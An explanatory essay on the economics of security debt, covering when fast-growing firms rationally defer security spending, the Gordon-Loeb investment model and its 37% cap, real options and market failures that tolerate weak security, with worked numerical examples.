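# The economics of deferring security investment in fast-growing technology firms

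## Security debt and the decision to put security off

A young software company with money for ten engineers may have to choose between assigning two of them to spend three months on a feature that wins customers and having them restrict who can reach the database that holds those customers' records. Many firms build the feature and leave the database for later. Software engineers use the term "security debt" for the security work a firm has put off, together with the risk and later repair costs this creates. Economists who study computer security ask when the delay is worthwhile and who bears its costs. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now face a version of this choice. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that hold its abilities, can run the model, so a developer that guards its weights poorly may be accumulating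 security debt too.

### From technical debt to security debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor to software in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on a program for managers of short-term securities. He compared shipping a first version of some code to taking out a loan. A little debt speeds the work, provided the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, every minute programmers spend struggling with code that is not quite right counts as interest, and a team that never repays can come to a standstill. He compared planning a whole program in detail before writing any of it to paying in full up front, and he thought small steps with frequent rewriting got a better product out sooner.

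Security people adopted the word "debt" piecemeal. In a short blog post, *Technical Debt*, Tackett (2005) wondered how an auditor could measure a firm's security debt, and complained that its consequences fall on partners and customers rather than on the people who chose it. Jarrett House North's *Technical Debt part II* (2008) describes a site for sharing music mixes whose developer had not written it to withstand common attacks. Attackers filled it with malware, Firefox began to block it, and the blogger called the outcome a kind of bankruptcy.

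The best-known account of security debt is *Security Debt* (2013), by Dan Geer, then head of information security at the investment firm In-Q-Tel, and Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the software-testing company Veracode. They argued that every software release adds new debt, because new code commonly contains vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker can exploit. Unlike an ordinary bug, which is triggered by accident, a vulnerability is triggered by an enemy. Geer and Wysopal compared a firm's vulnerabilities to a debt note now held by "someone who is out to get you", who can demand payment at the worst possible moment.

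Two writers had already disagreed about how to measure security debt. In Veracode's *A Financial Model for Application Security Debt* (2011), Wysopal equated the debt with expected loss, the probability of a breach multiplied by the loss if it happens. His example was a financial firm with 100,000 records in an important application. He put the yearly chance of a breach through SQL injection (an attack that enters database commands through a field such as a login form) at 15.5% and the cost at $248 a record, which gives an expected loss of $3,844,000 for one year and one type of flaw. He got the 15.5% by multiplying a figure from Verizon's breach investigations by one from a Forrester survey, in which 62% of organisations reported a breach of a critical application within twelve months, and he conceded that this reasoning was tenuous.

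Russell Thomas thought Wysopal's definition of the debt was wrong, as well as his data. In the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Fixes to Wysopal's Application Security Debt Metric* (2011), he argued that the principal is the cost of repairing the code and the interest is the losses from breaches. The original cost of the project roughly limits the principal, since even a complete rewrite would cost about that much. If a $1 million project has a 5% chance of needing no repair, an 80% chance of minor fixes that add 10% to the cost, and a 15% chance of a large rewrite that adds 50%, the expected principal is $155,000. The interest has no such limit and can include one enormous final payment. It also does not grow in proportion to the number of flaws. By Wysopal's arithmetic, an application with five SQL injection flaws has nearly four times the expected loss of one with a single such flaw and four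 of a rarer type, but a determined attacker needs only one flaw to get in.

Thomas's version is more useful because it separates a cost that managers control from one that attackers control. Principal is the cost of fixing a weakness after the system is built and in use, and interest is the expected loss while the weakness stays open. *Security Debt* (Martinez, Quintano and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed 22 publications, reached much the same view of interest. Interest on security debt is extra risk, rather than the extra work of ordinary technical debt, and the firm pays mainly when someone exploits the flaw, which may never happen. Default occurs when the whole debt falls due at once and the firm cannot cover it. Geer and Wysopal also described a voluntary bankruptcy, in which a firm throws the old code away and starts again, as Microsoft did with version 6.0 of its web server, IIS.

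*Security Debt in Practice* (Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood, 2025) distinguishes wilful debt, a deliberate trade of safety for faster delivery, from unintentional debt, which results from ignorance or poor training. Only wilful debt is a decision in the economist's sense. The term has since come to cover much more than code. A 2026 white paper from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, counted outdated systems and underfunded security programmes as security debt.

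### Where the comparison with a loan fails

Security debt, unlike financial debt, has no lender. *Managing Technical Debt* (Allman, 2012) lists three usual properties of a financial debt: the lender wants the money back, the borrower pays interest, and failure to repay is very costly. A lender also checks the borrower's credit, writes down the terms and sometimes refuses. A firm that skips access controls faces no such check and no repayment schedule, and may not know it has taken on a debt. Some technical debts never need to be repaid because the system goes out of service first. Allman thought the most pernicious difference was that the person who takes on technical debt can usually leave its consequences to others, such as the engineers who inherit the code, the help desk and the users.

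The interest rate is also unknown, and Geer and Wysopal found it unclear which of several models of interest should guide a decision. They wrote that suppliers in effect assert a rate near zero, since the message of every software licence is "It is not our fault" and courts have tended to hold users to the terms they accepted. A low rate makes it attractive to roll the debt over. A supplier that replaces its code often enough can keep ahead of attackers, who need time to learn each version, and Google at that time was replacing its Chrome browser every three to five days. The drawback is that outside testers are always reporting on a version that has already been replaced.

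Geer and Wysopal expected the low interest rate on security debt to rise, and warned of a "rate shock". Something close to one may be under way, and it can raise a firm's rate without any change in what the firm does. In May 2026, as Computer Weekly reported, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that skilled people with AI tools can exploit accumulated technical debt "at scale and at pace". He expected a "forced correction" and a rush of software updates. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the debt comes from putting short-term gains ahead of resilient products.

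With security debt, an attacker triggers the default, rather than a missed payment. Allman cites a better comparison from the consultant Steve Freeman, who likens it to selling an unhedged call option. The seller collects a modest sum today and usually keeps it, but owes an amount with no upper limit if the price rises. Even this comparison understates the firm's risk, because attackers, unlike share prices, choose their victims. A company that has grown from a thousand customers to a million is a better target, and its old shortcuts are still in place. By then, it may also be unable to escape the debt by replacing its software. Geer and Wysopal noted that some software has too many users to be replaced, so its makers can only add protective layers, each of which gives attackers more code to attack.

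### What waiting costs, and whom

Suppose, to use invented figures, that locking down a firm's database costs $100,000 in engineers' time today. In two years, once the firm has built other features around it, the same job will cost $200,000.

A bill due in two years costs a firm less than the same bill due now, because the firm can use the money in the meantime. Discounted at 25% a year, a high rate that suits a risky young firm, a $200,000 repair bill due in two years is equivalent to $128,000 today ($200,000 ÷ 1.25²). If the firm also has an even chance of closing before then, the expected cost falls to $64,000, because it would never make the repair if it closed.

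The firm must weigh that against the expected loss while the database is open. If each year carries a 5% chance of a breach costing $300,000 in investigation, legal fees and lost business, the expected loss is $15,000 a year, or at most $30,000 over the two years. Waiting therefore costs the firm about $94,000 and acting now costs $100,000, not counting any customers won by the feature. The firm waits, and on these numbers it is right to do so by a small margin. At a discount rate of 15%, acting now would cost less.

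The $300,000 is the private loss, the part of the harm that falls on the firm. The database also holds records on 100,000 people. If a breach costs each of them $20 in fraud and wasted time, they lose $2 million in total, which makes the expected loss $100,000 a year. Economists call this external loss an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Adding it raises the cost of waiting from $94,000 to as much as $294,000, and no plausible discount rate will bring that below $100,000.

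Real cases can be lopsided in the same way. In the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, an American firm that processes medical payments, the attackers got in where the company had not consistently required a second proof of identity at login. Billing and prescriptions stopped across the country, and ISACA notes that some healthcare providers took out personal loans to stay open. *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012) reports that the Rustock botnet, a network of hijacked computers, earned its operators about $3.5 million in 2010 while sending roughly a third of the world's spam. Fighting spam cost about $1 billion a year at the time, and Anderson estimated that the botnet did a hundred dollars of damage to others for every dollar its operators earned.

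Customers could in principle make the firm take their losses into account by refusing to buy from careless suppliers, but sellers know more than buyers about how secure a product is. Anderson took this point about information asymmetry from George Akerlof's work on used cars, which sell at a discount because buyers cannot tell the good ones from the bad, and applied it to security in a 2001 paper that helped to found the field of security economics. If two firms offer the same feature at the same price and only one has spent $100,000 to secure its database, the buyer sees no difference between them.

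### Why firms wait

Four pressures recur in explanations of security debt, and they do not all work in the same way.

Growth is the most obvious reason to put security off. Geer and Wysopal wrote that a new company takes on financial debt to reach its market in time, and technical debt for the same reason. Allman observed that customers usually buy features. Where a market tends towards one dominant product, a late entrant may have no business left to protect. Anderson attributed the insecurity of Windows to this pressure rather than to careless engineers. In his account, Microsoft had to please software developers at least as much as users to win its race against the Mac and OS/2.

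The second is that nobody sees the payoff. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies of firms in industries from semiconductors to oil. Staff there had a fixed number of hours to split between producing and improving. When output fell short, managers pushed for more production, and people found the time by skipping maintenance, documentation and training. Output rose at once, and the damage arrived only after a "grace period". By then the gap between target and performance had widened, and another shortcut looked more justified. These were not security studies, so the lesson applies by analogy. If anything, the problem is worse in security, because skipped maintenance eventually makes machines fail, while a founder who leaves a database open may see no harm for years and cannot tell good judgement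 from luck. Rindell, Bernsmed and Jaatun (2019), in *Managing Security in Software*, add that security work reaches managers as reactive testing, done out of necessity.

The third pressure to put security off is that others bear some of the costs of poor security. Wysopal limited his 2011 model to firms that run their own software because a vendor that bears no liability has passed most of its security debt to its customers. Making firms spend more is not a complete remedy, because a large security budget can go with poor security. Anderson had been puzzled that American banks spent less on security than British ones although they bore more of the liability for card fraud. The economist Hal Varian suggested to him that the law had shielded British banks from the consequences of fraud, so they grew careless and suffered an epidemic of it.

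The fourth pressure is that repair costs rise with delay. A manager who foresees the rise has a reason to act early. After a delay, though, the job is bigger and competes with more features for the same engineers, so putting it off for another quarter looks better than it did before. Allman called this compound interest. ISACA draws the process as a curve that steepens with time but plots no data on it, and the claim needs to be measured before anyone relies on it.

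### Good for the firm, good for everyone

People who argue about security debt often confuse whether deferral is good for the firm with whether it is good for everyone affected. Waiting was good for the hypothetical firm above but, unless users valued the feature very highly, bad for everyone affected taken together. Sometimes deferral is good on both counts. A prototype that holds no real data can do without access controls, and a shortcut in a system about to be shut down harms few people. Customers also benefit from getting a useful product sooner, which should count when judging the overall effect. But a sale taken from a rival with an equally good product increases the firm's revenue and does little for anyone else.

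The outcome of putting security off is a poor guide to whether the decision was sound. Allman describes how the chief information officer of the University of California, Berkeley, declined to spend $1 million on an upgrade to CalMail, the university's e-mail system, because the upgrade would have been used for only twelve months. In November 2011 two disks failed in quick succession during a peak in use, and the system went down. Allman regards the decision as a bet, taken knowingly, that turned out badly but could easily have turned out well. By the same reasoning, a firm that skipped its security work and never suffered a breach has not shown that it chose well.

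The right remedy depends on why founders defer security. Better information should change their decision if they have misjudged their own risk. But if they have judged it correctly and the harm falls on their customers, that information will only confirm the decision, and they will keep deferring until their firm has to pay for the harm.

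## When waiting pays for a single firm: the investment models

The firm with the open database had only to choose when to make one repair. Managers usually face a harder problem, because they must also choose how much security to buy. In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting professors at the University of Maryland, published the standard model of how much to buy. ActiveCyber (2026), a computer security website, reported that it had been cited more than 2,100 times, including over 160 times since 2025. Later writers added time to the problem and explained when a firm benefits from waiting.

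### The Gordon-Loeb model

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) describe a firm that already has some protection and is deciding how much more to spend on one set of information, such as a customer list. The firm loses a sum λ if an attack succeeds. The chance of an attack is t, and the chance that an attack succeeds, given the protection already in place, is v, the vulnerability. A firm has more control over its own weaknesses than over its attackers, so Gordon and Loeb hold t fixed and multiply it by λ to get L, the potential loss. With no further spending, the firm's expected loss is vL.

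Now let the firm spend a sum z, and write S(z, v) for the chance that an attack succeeds afterwards. Gordon and Loeb assume that spending always lowers S, that each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum lowers it to zero. The firm avoids an expected loss of (v − S)L and pays z to do so. It therefore chooses the z that makes

(v − S(z, v))L − z

as large as possible. At the best z, the last dollar spent cuts the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Past that point security costs more than it saves, which is why a well-run firm will knowingly leave some weaknesses open.

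One of the simplest forms of S is v/(az + 1), where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. Suppose that an attack is certain, v is 0.3, L is $10 million and a is 3 per million dollars. Without any security spending, the firm's expected loss is $3 million. The last dollar spent saves one dollar when avL/(az + 1)² = 1, so the best spending is z = (√(avL) − 1)/a = (√9 − 1)/3, or $0.67 million. This lowers the chance of a breach from 30% to 10% and the expected loss to $1 million, for a total cost of $1.67 million. Spending another $0.33 million would lower the chance only to 7.5% and reduce the expected loss by $0.25 million, which is less than the extra spending.

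The same formula gives a best spending of zero whenever avL is 1 or less. With v and a as above, that covers any firm with less than about $1.1 million to lose. A young company with a few hundred customers may well be in that position, and would then be right to spend nothing on security. The best spending rises as the company grows, even if its software and its attackers stay the same. It is $0.67 million at a potential loss of $10 million, and $1.67 million at $40 million. A firm that doubles in size every year can therefore be right to spend nothing now but need a security budget within a year.

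Gordon and Loeb showed that a firm should not always spend the most on its weakest systems. In their second family of functions, S = v^(az + 1), very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With a potential loss of $400,000 and a equal to 0.00001 per dollar, the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1, because the information is already fairly safe, and nothing if v is above about 0.7, because the money would achieve too little. Their example is news that a firm is trying to sell a business unit, which can leak through so many people that watching them all is not worth the cost. If neglected software behaves this way, a firm can put off repairs for so long that moderate spending is no longer worthwhile.

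It is an open question whether software behaves this way. In the first family, the best level of spending always rises with vulnerability. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) gives a condition that separates the two cases. Spending should rise with vulnerability if a dollar reduces the chance of a breach more in a weak system than in a strong one. That is plausible for a database with no password, which is cheap to improve. It is less plausible for an old program with thousands of flaws, where fixing one leaves an attacker plenty of others.

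### How far the 37% cap holds

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both of their families, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The cap is a share of the expected loss, not of the sum at stake. The firm in the example above has $10 million to lose but an expected loss of $3 million, so it should never spend more than $1.1 million. The best spending is usually below the cap. For functions of the form v/(az + 1)^b, the highest possible share is (b/(b + 1))^(b + 1), which is 25% when b is 1 and 30% when b is 2, and rises towards 37% as b grows. The firm in the example spends 22% of its expected loss.

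Gordon and Loeb left open whether the cap holds for every function that meets their assumptions, and it does not. Kjell Hausken gave the first counterexamples in a 2006 article, which dropped the assumption that each dollar achieves less than the one before. One of his curves is S-shaped, so early spending does little and later spending does much more. This shape suits a control that is nearly useless until it is complete, such as a second login check, which does little if it covers only half of a firm's entry points. A firm facing this curve should either spend enough to get past the unproductive stage or spend nothing.

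Jan Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), thought Hausken had strayed far from the original model, and showed that the best spending could exceed the cap under that model's assumptions. Willemson began with a threat that a firm can remove completely for a finite sum M, with S = v(1 − z/M)^k. When k is close to 2 and M equals the expected loss, the firm should spend half of the expected loss. The result still held after Willemson changed the end of the curve so that no amount of spending gave perfect safety, as Gordon and Loeb require. When Willemson also dropped the technical requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous, the best spending could be as close as desired to 100% of the expected loss.

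Lelarge's paper explains why the cap holds in some cases and fails in others. Suppose a firm can choose among many separate protections, each of which removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk, and can buy any of them in part. A sensible firm first buys the one that removes the largest proportion per dollar. That control might cut a 30% chance of a breach to 15%, and a second at the same price might remove only three-tenths of what is left, taking it to 10.5%. The proportion of remaining risk that each extra dollar removes therefore never rises as spending grows, a property called log-convexity.

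Lelarge proved that log-convexity is enough to cap the best spending, z, at 1/e of the original expected loss, vL. Let p be the chance of a breach at z, and r the ratio of z to the remaining expected loss, pL. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so it removes a proportion 1/(pL) of the remaining risk. Log-convexity means that every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion, so the original vulnerability v was at least p × e^r. Since z = r × pL, it is at most r × e^(−r) × vL, and r × e^(−r) is at most 1/e. Willemson's function breaks the cap because it is not log-convex. As spending approaches M, each dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the one before.

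Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, extended the cap at about the same time. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits Baryshnikov with proving the rule in full generality, but that overstates the result, because Willemson's example meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions and exceeds the cap. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 article by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou, more carefully describes Lelarge and Baryshnikov as having extended the rule to a large array of functions, and accepts that the rule can fail when Lelarge's assumptions don't hold.

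Willemson thought the real difficulty was empirical, since nobody had shown that any function in either family describes an actual system. In a later paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson argued that the original conditions also lacked a basic restriction on how the risk remaining after investment depends on the initial risk.

Small firms have a more practical reason to distrust the cap. As Gordon and Loeb say, it depends on the firm being able to buy security in small amounts, but a company with no security staff must first hire someone. Suppose the firm in the example above must pay a fixed $0.5 million before any other spending does any good. Its best total becomes $1.17 million, or 39% of the expected loss. If the fixed cost is more than $1.33 million, it exceeds the gain from investing, and the firm should spend nothing. Fixed costs therefore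 favour delay in a small firm, but this reason no longer applies to a large firm that can spread them over more customers.

### Waiting to learn whether the threat is real

Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period, so a firm can choose how much to spend on security but not when. They considered delay in a 2003 paper with William Lucyshyn, and Gordon (2007) summarised the argument for a committee of the US Congress in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*. Firms find it hard to estimate what security will save, so it is often best to put off some investments until they know more. Economists call the ability to wait a deferment option, and it can be worth money, as an option on a share can. It is a kind of real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make, postpone or abandon an investment.

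Suppose that a protection costs $1 million whether the firm buys it now or in a year. The firm thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals are interested in its kind of data. If they are, going without protection will cost it $0.4 million in the coming year and $2.2 million in the years after. If they are not, it will lose nothing. Buying now prevents an expected loss of $1.3 million, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $0.3 million. But suppose the firm will know by the end of the year whether the threat is real. If it waits, it avoids the $1 million purchase when there is no threat, which saves an expected $0.5 million, but it takes on an expected loss of $0.2 million during the year. Waiting is therefore better than buying now by $0.3 million.

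That advantage exists only because the firm doesn't know whether the threat is real. If it already put the chance of a real threat at 90%, waiting would save an expected $0.1 million and cost $0.36 million, so it should buy at once. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) argue in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* that because an option to defer is worth more when uncertainty is greater, firms that share information about attacks will have less reason to put security off. An individual firm might instead have more reason to wait if its peers' reports showed that the threat was remote. In *Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment*, Chronopoulos and colleagues (2018) model when to install a security control and find that greater uncertainty about the cost of attacks raises the value of the option.

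Gordon and colleagues use the American retailer Target as an example. Target discovered a major breach in December 2013 and said in its next annual report that it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-card technology. Gordon and colleagues also studied Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, and concluded that firms immediately and substantially raise security spending after a serious breach. This is consistent with the idea that firms wait for news before investing, but it is weak evidence. All four firms had been breached, so the cases show nothing about firms that waited and were not breached. Executives of Target and Neiman Marcus also had to answer questions in Congress, which may have affected spending as much as any new information about risk. Target had also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on security in the years before the breach, so it had not put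 off all security investment.

An option to wait is valuable only if the firm can still act on what it learns. Suppose the criminals in the example need only one visit, and what they copy in the first year causes the whole $2.6 million loss. Waiting then costs an expected $1.3 million and still saves only $0.5 million. A firm whose website goes down for a day can restore it and buy better protection after a modest loss, but a firm whose secret design is stolen learns that the threat was real too late to protect the design.

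Waiting also has no value if the firm would not notice an attack. Suppose that a real threat has a 20% chance of causing a breach in the first year, and that the firm notices only half of such breaches. A year with no sign of trouble is then 90% likely if the threat is real and certain if it is not. If the firm initially thought the threat was 50% likely to be real, it should lower that estimate only to 47% after such a year, so it has run the risk and learned almost nothing. Firms that defer all security spending are likely to spend nothing on detection either, so they learn the least from waiting.

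### Survival odds and scarce money

A firm can have a good reason to wait even when it has nothing to learn by waiting. As in the database example, it may close before the postponed repair falls due, and the reason to wait is stronger when closure is more likely.

Suppose a fix costs $1 million now or $1.5 million in a year, and the firm discounts future costs at 20% a year. If it waits, it faces a 5% chance of a $4 million breach during the year. The later fix has a present value of $1.25 million, but the firm pays for it only if it survives the year. The expected breach loss is $0.2 million, or $0.17 million in present value, and the firm bears it whether or not it survives. If the firm has a 60% chance of survival, waiting costs an expected $0.75 million for the fix and $0.17 million for the breach risk. The total of $0.92 million is less than $1 million, so the firm should wait. If the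 chance of survival is 95%, the later fix alone costs an expected $1.19 million, so the firm should do the work now.

| Chance of surviving the year | Later fix, expected cost today | Breach risk, expected cost today | Total cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.50m | $0.17m | $0.67m | Wait |
| 60% | $0.75m | $0.17m | $0.92m | Wait |
| 80% | $1.00m | $0.17m | $1.17m | Fix now |
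| 95% | $1.19m | $0.17m | $1.35m | Fix now |

Deferral pays only while the firm's chance of survival is below two-thirds. A company that raises a large sum from investors or signs one big customer may go from the second row of the table to the fourth within a month. Its engineers may not revisit the decision to defer, because the software hasn't changed and the decision was right when they made it. The calculation leaves out the people whose records the firm held, who may still suffer from a breach after the firm closes.

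Shortage of capital can justify delay even in a firm that is almost sure to survive. The 20% discount rate assumes that the firm can raise money at that rate for everything worth doing, in which case it would pay for both the fix and the new feature. Many young firms cannot raise that much, so the fix has to compete with the best other use of the same cash. If a million dollars spent on sales would be worth $1.7 million in a year, the right discount rate is 70%. That is above the 62.5% break-even rate for the firm with a 95% chance of survival, so that firm should wait after all.

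Adding a limit on capital to the Gordon-Loeb model also lowers the amount of security worth buying. If the earlier firm, with its expected loss of $3 million, brings in $3 for each dollar it puts into its product, it should stop spending on security when the last dollar saves $3 instead of $1. Its best security budget falls from $0.67 million to $0.24 million, and it accepts a 17% chance of a breach instead of 10%. If the product brought in $9 for every dollar, the firm should spend nothing on security. *'Context, Content, Process' Approach to Align Information Security Investments* (2015), which compares several investment models, notes that Gordon and Loeb set no budget and concludes that their model suits a firm with unlimited funds.

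Gordon told Congress that security is also at a disadvantage because executives would rather raise profits by increasing sales than by reducing losses. He attributed this to the stock market, which rewards growth as well as efficiency. This preference differs from a true shortage of capital. If capital is short and the product brings in $3 for every dollar spent, a founder makes the best use of the firm's money by turning down a security project that would return less. But turning down a project that would return more, because investors like growth, makes the firm poorer.

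### Attackers, inputs and engineers' time

Gordon and Loeb hold the chance of an attack fixed, and they acknowledge that their model ignores attackers who change their plans when a firm improves its defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains as the firm does. The best level of defence spending then no longer varies smoothly with the system's initial weakness, and can jump between everything and nothing. It may be worth spending as much as the whole potential loss L, far above 37% of the expected loss. Over broad ranges of initial weakness, the Gordon-Loeb model recommends too little.

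Delay can also be safer when attackers choose targets by expected gain. In *Rational Theory of Information Security Battle* (Goto and Tatsumi, 2016), an attacker's reward depends on the target, so attackers have no incentive to pursue small gains. Having little worth stealing therefore protects a start-up while it stays small. As it grows, its potential loss and its appeal to attackers rise together, so a model with a fixed t will understate how fast the case for deferral disappears. Being a small target protects less against attacks that take almost no effort to repeat, such as automated internet-wide scans for one known flaw.

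Other papers add time to the Gordon-Loeb model directly. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends it to several periods and drops the requirement that S be smooth, to study how a new technology affects the best investment. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) models attacks that arrive in clusters. If attacks do cluster, a firm that has just been attacked has much less reason to wait than one that has not.

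None of these refinements helps much if managers cannot supply the numbers. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to find t or v, and Gordon told Congress that estimating the probabilities is "more an art than a science". The most important losses, such as customers who quietly leave, are hard to see even after a breach. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a planning tool built on such models, lists the difficulty of estimating their parameters for real cases as one obstacle to finding the best amount to invest. Small errors can reverse the answer. In the deferral example, the firm with a 60% chance of survival should wait if the chance of a breach is 5% but fix the problem now if it is 8%. Few founders could tell those two probabilities apart, so a result that favors waiting is better evidence that the choice is close than that waiting is correct.

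Gordon answered that the model is a framework rather than a solution, and that a firm is better off on average with sound economic reasoning than without it. That defence works best for moderate losses. Gordon and Loeb say their model is not meant for catastrophic losses or the protection of national assets, because a firm facing ruin will not treat a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a certain loss of the average amount. They expect a risk-averse firm to spend more. In a start-up, the owners may disagree about how much to spend, since a founder whose whole wealth is in the company has reason to insure against its collapse, whereas an investor with shares in fifty companies can judge each by its average result.

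The models also measure security investment in dollars, although a young firm may instead lack engineers who understand its system. A firm that moves two engineers from building a feature to securing its database pays the same salaries but gives up the feature. If it could hire two more equally good engineers, it could do both for the cost of their wages, but newcomers need months to learn the code, and the engineers who teach them are the ones already in short supply. This is a further reason to wait until the team is larger, unless the people who wrote the code will have left by then. A newly funded company may therefore be past the point where deferral made sense and have enough money for repairs but no engineers free to make them.

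## Why markets tolerate weak security: models of customers, rivals and outsiders

The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model has no rival that could launch first, and it counts only its own losses. Real firms may face such rivals and sell to customers who may be unable to judge security, and a breach at one firm can hurt people who never dealt with it. Economists have modelled each of these complications, and in most of the models a firm has more reason to neglect security than it would have by itself.

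### The race to be first

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) traces the habit of shipping insecure software to the economics of information markets. Many information products are worth more to each user when more people use them (a network effect), so a small lead tends to grow. Developers who expected the PC to outsell the Mac wrote programs for the PC first, and the extra programs persuaded more people to buy PCs. Software is also expensive to write and almost free to copy, so rivals with similar products will drive the price towards zero unless each has some hold on its customers. Switching costs, the trouble and expense of moving to another supplier, provide that hold. Anderson cites a result that a customer base is worth the total cost of switching for all its customers. By that rule, if 100,000 customers would each lose $50 in time and trouble by leaving, the customer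 base is worth $5 million.

These conditions tend to produce one dominant firm, which makes an early launch very valuable. Suppose two firms have an even chance of winning a market worth $100 million to the winner. One of them is the firm from the Gordon-Loeb example, which faces an expected loss of $3 million if it spends nothing on security. If securing the product takes three months and lowers the firm's chance of winning to 40%, the delay costs $10 million on average, so the firm should launch now. Anderson thought Microsoft's reputed philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", was perfectly rational in many markets of this kind, although cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

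The rival faces the same incentives. If both firms spent the three months on security, each would still have an even chance of winning, and customers would get a safer product a little later. But either firm would gain by skipping the delay while the other waited, so both hurry and neither improves its odds.

Version 3 may not fix security for users either. Security makes work harder for the outside developers whom Microsoft had to please. Anderson observed that the access controls in Windows NT were often irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator privileges. Anderson and Moore write in *Information Security Economics* that once a vendor dominates its market, it may add more security than users need, in a form that makes leaving harder. Anderson's example was Passport, Microsoft's service for logging on to many websites with one password. Sites that joined had to run Microsoft's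 own server software, and the service held its users' credit card details in one place, which made it a huge target.

The argument's weakest assumption is that one firm takes the whole market, a simplification Anderson acknowledged. *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* (2019) argues that security can lead rival platforms to coexist where a monopoly might otherwise form. If the market has room for several firms, a firm that launches late loses some sales rather than its whole business. In the example, spending $0.67 million on security lowers the firm's expected loss from $3 million to $1 million, a net saving of about $1.3 million. The firm should therefore secure its product first only if the delay would lower its chance of winning by less than about 1.3 percentage points. Competition on security is therefore most plausible in markets where a firm can tolerate coming second.

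### Buyers who cannot see security

A firm might still take the extra three months if customers would pay for the result. Anderson uses Akerlof's used-car example to explain why they often won't. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so buyers learn to expect a bad car and the price falls to $1,000.

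A software firm, unlike the owner of a used car, chooses the quality of what it sells. Suppose that security costs a firm $5 per customer and is worth $20 to the customer. Customers can't tell which suppliers provide it but think half do, so they pay any supplier $10 extra. A firm that provides security keeps $5 of that, while a firm that doesn't keeps all $10. Firms therefore drop security until customers stop paying extra, although every customer would have paid $5 for real security. Anderson and Moore think software can be worse than a market for lemons, because the vendor may not know how secure its own product is. Even an honest vendor then can't reliably tell buyers how secure the product is.

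Independent testing is the obvious remedy, but how well it works depends on who pays the tester. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme, the government tested products that it would rely on itself. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays and can shop around for the least demanding laboratory. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and did not find the Common Criteria approach satisfactory in any of them. Disputed cases are not a representative sample of all evaluations, but vendors have an incentive to shop around in every such evaluation.

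Some firms do advertise their security. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, notes that Google promoted its Chrome browser on speed, simplicity and security. An advertisement alone does not solve the lemons problem, since a careless firm can run the same one. Firms can compete on security only if buyers can check it, such as a large company whose IT department examines a supplier before signing. Security may therefore become profitable for a start-up when it moves from selling to consumers to selling the same product to corporations.

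### Sell first, fix later

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, explain why a software firm might release a product early even without competitors or uninformed customers. When the firm finds a fault after release, it writes one patch, which costs about as much to send to a million users as to a thousand, whereas a carmaker has to repair every car. In their model, a larger market therefore encourages a software firm to release its product earlier, with more bugs, and fix it afterwards, but market size does not affect the quality of a physical product.

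In an invented example, a firm can remove a fault by launching a month late, which costs it $5 in lost profit per user. Or it can launch on time and write a patch for $200,000, while the fault costs it $1 per user until the patch is ready. With 10,000 users, the delay costs $50,000 and patching later costs $210,000, so the firm should fix the fault first. With 100,000 users, the delay costs $500,000 and patching later costs $300,000, so the firm should launch. The two options cost the same at 50,000 users. A fast-growing firm that expects to pass that number has good reason to release software that a small firm would hold back.

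In the 2006 journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, contrary to the usual complaint that software companies release too early. The example can produce the same result. If an extra month's use is worth $3 more to each user than its price, a month's delay costs the firm and its users a combined $8 per user. An early launch is then best overall with about 29,000 users or more, but the firm chooses one only with at least 50,000.

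That conclusion applies better to ordinary bugs than to security flaws. Suppose the fault also lets in thieves, who cost each user $10 before the patch is ready. An early launch now causes $11 of harm and $8 of benefit per user, so it is a net loss at any number of users. But the firm's own figures have not changed, so it still launches early at 50,000 users.

A patch is also a less complete repair for a security flaw than for a bug that merely crashes a program. Users have to install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. Jo points out that Microsoft had released a patch two months before the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017, which still disrupted hospitals in England. Cheap patching reduces the vendor's repair costs more than it reduces users' losses.

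Arora and colleagues also added a second firm to their 2003 model. The firm whose product is worth more to customers always launches earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, but invests more in patching. In a sense this firm competes on security, by promising quick repairs, but the competition makes its first version worse.

### When security wins customers

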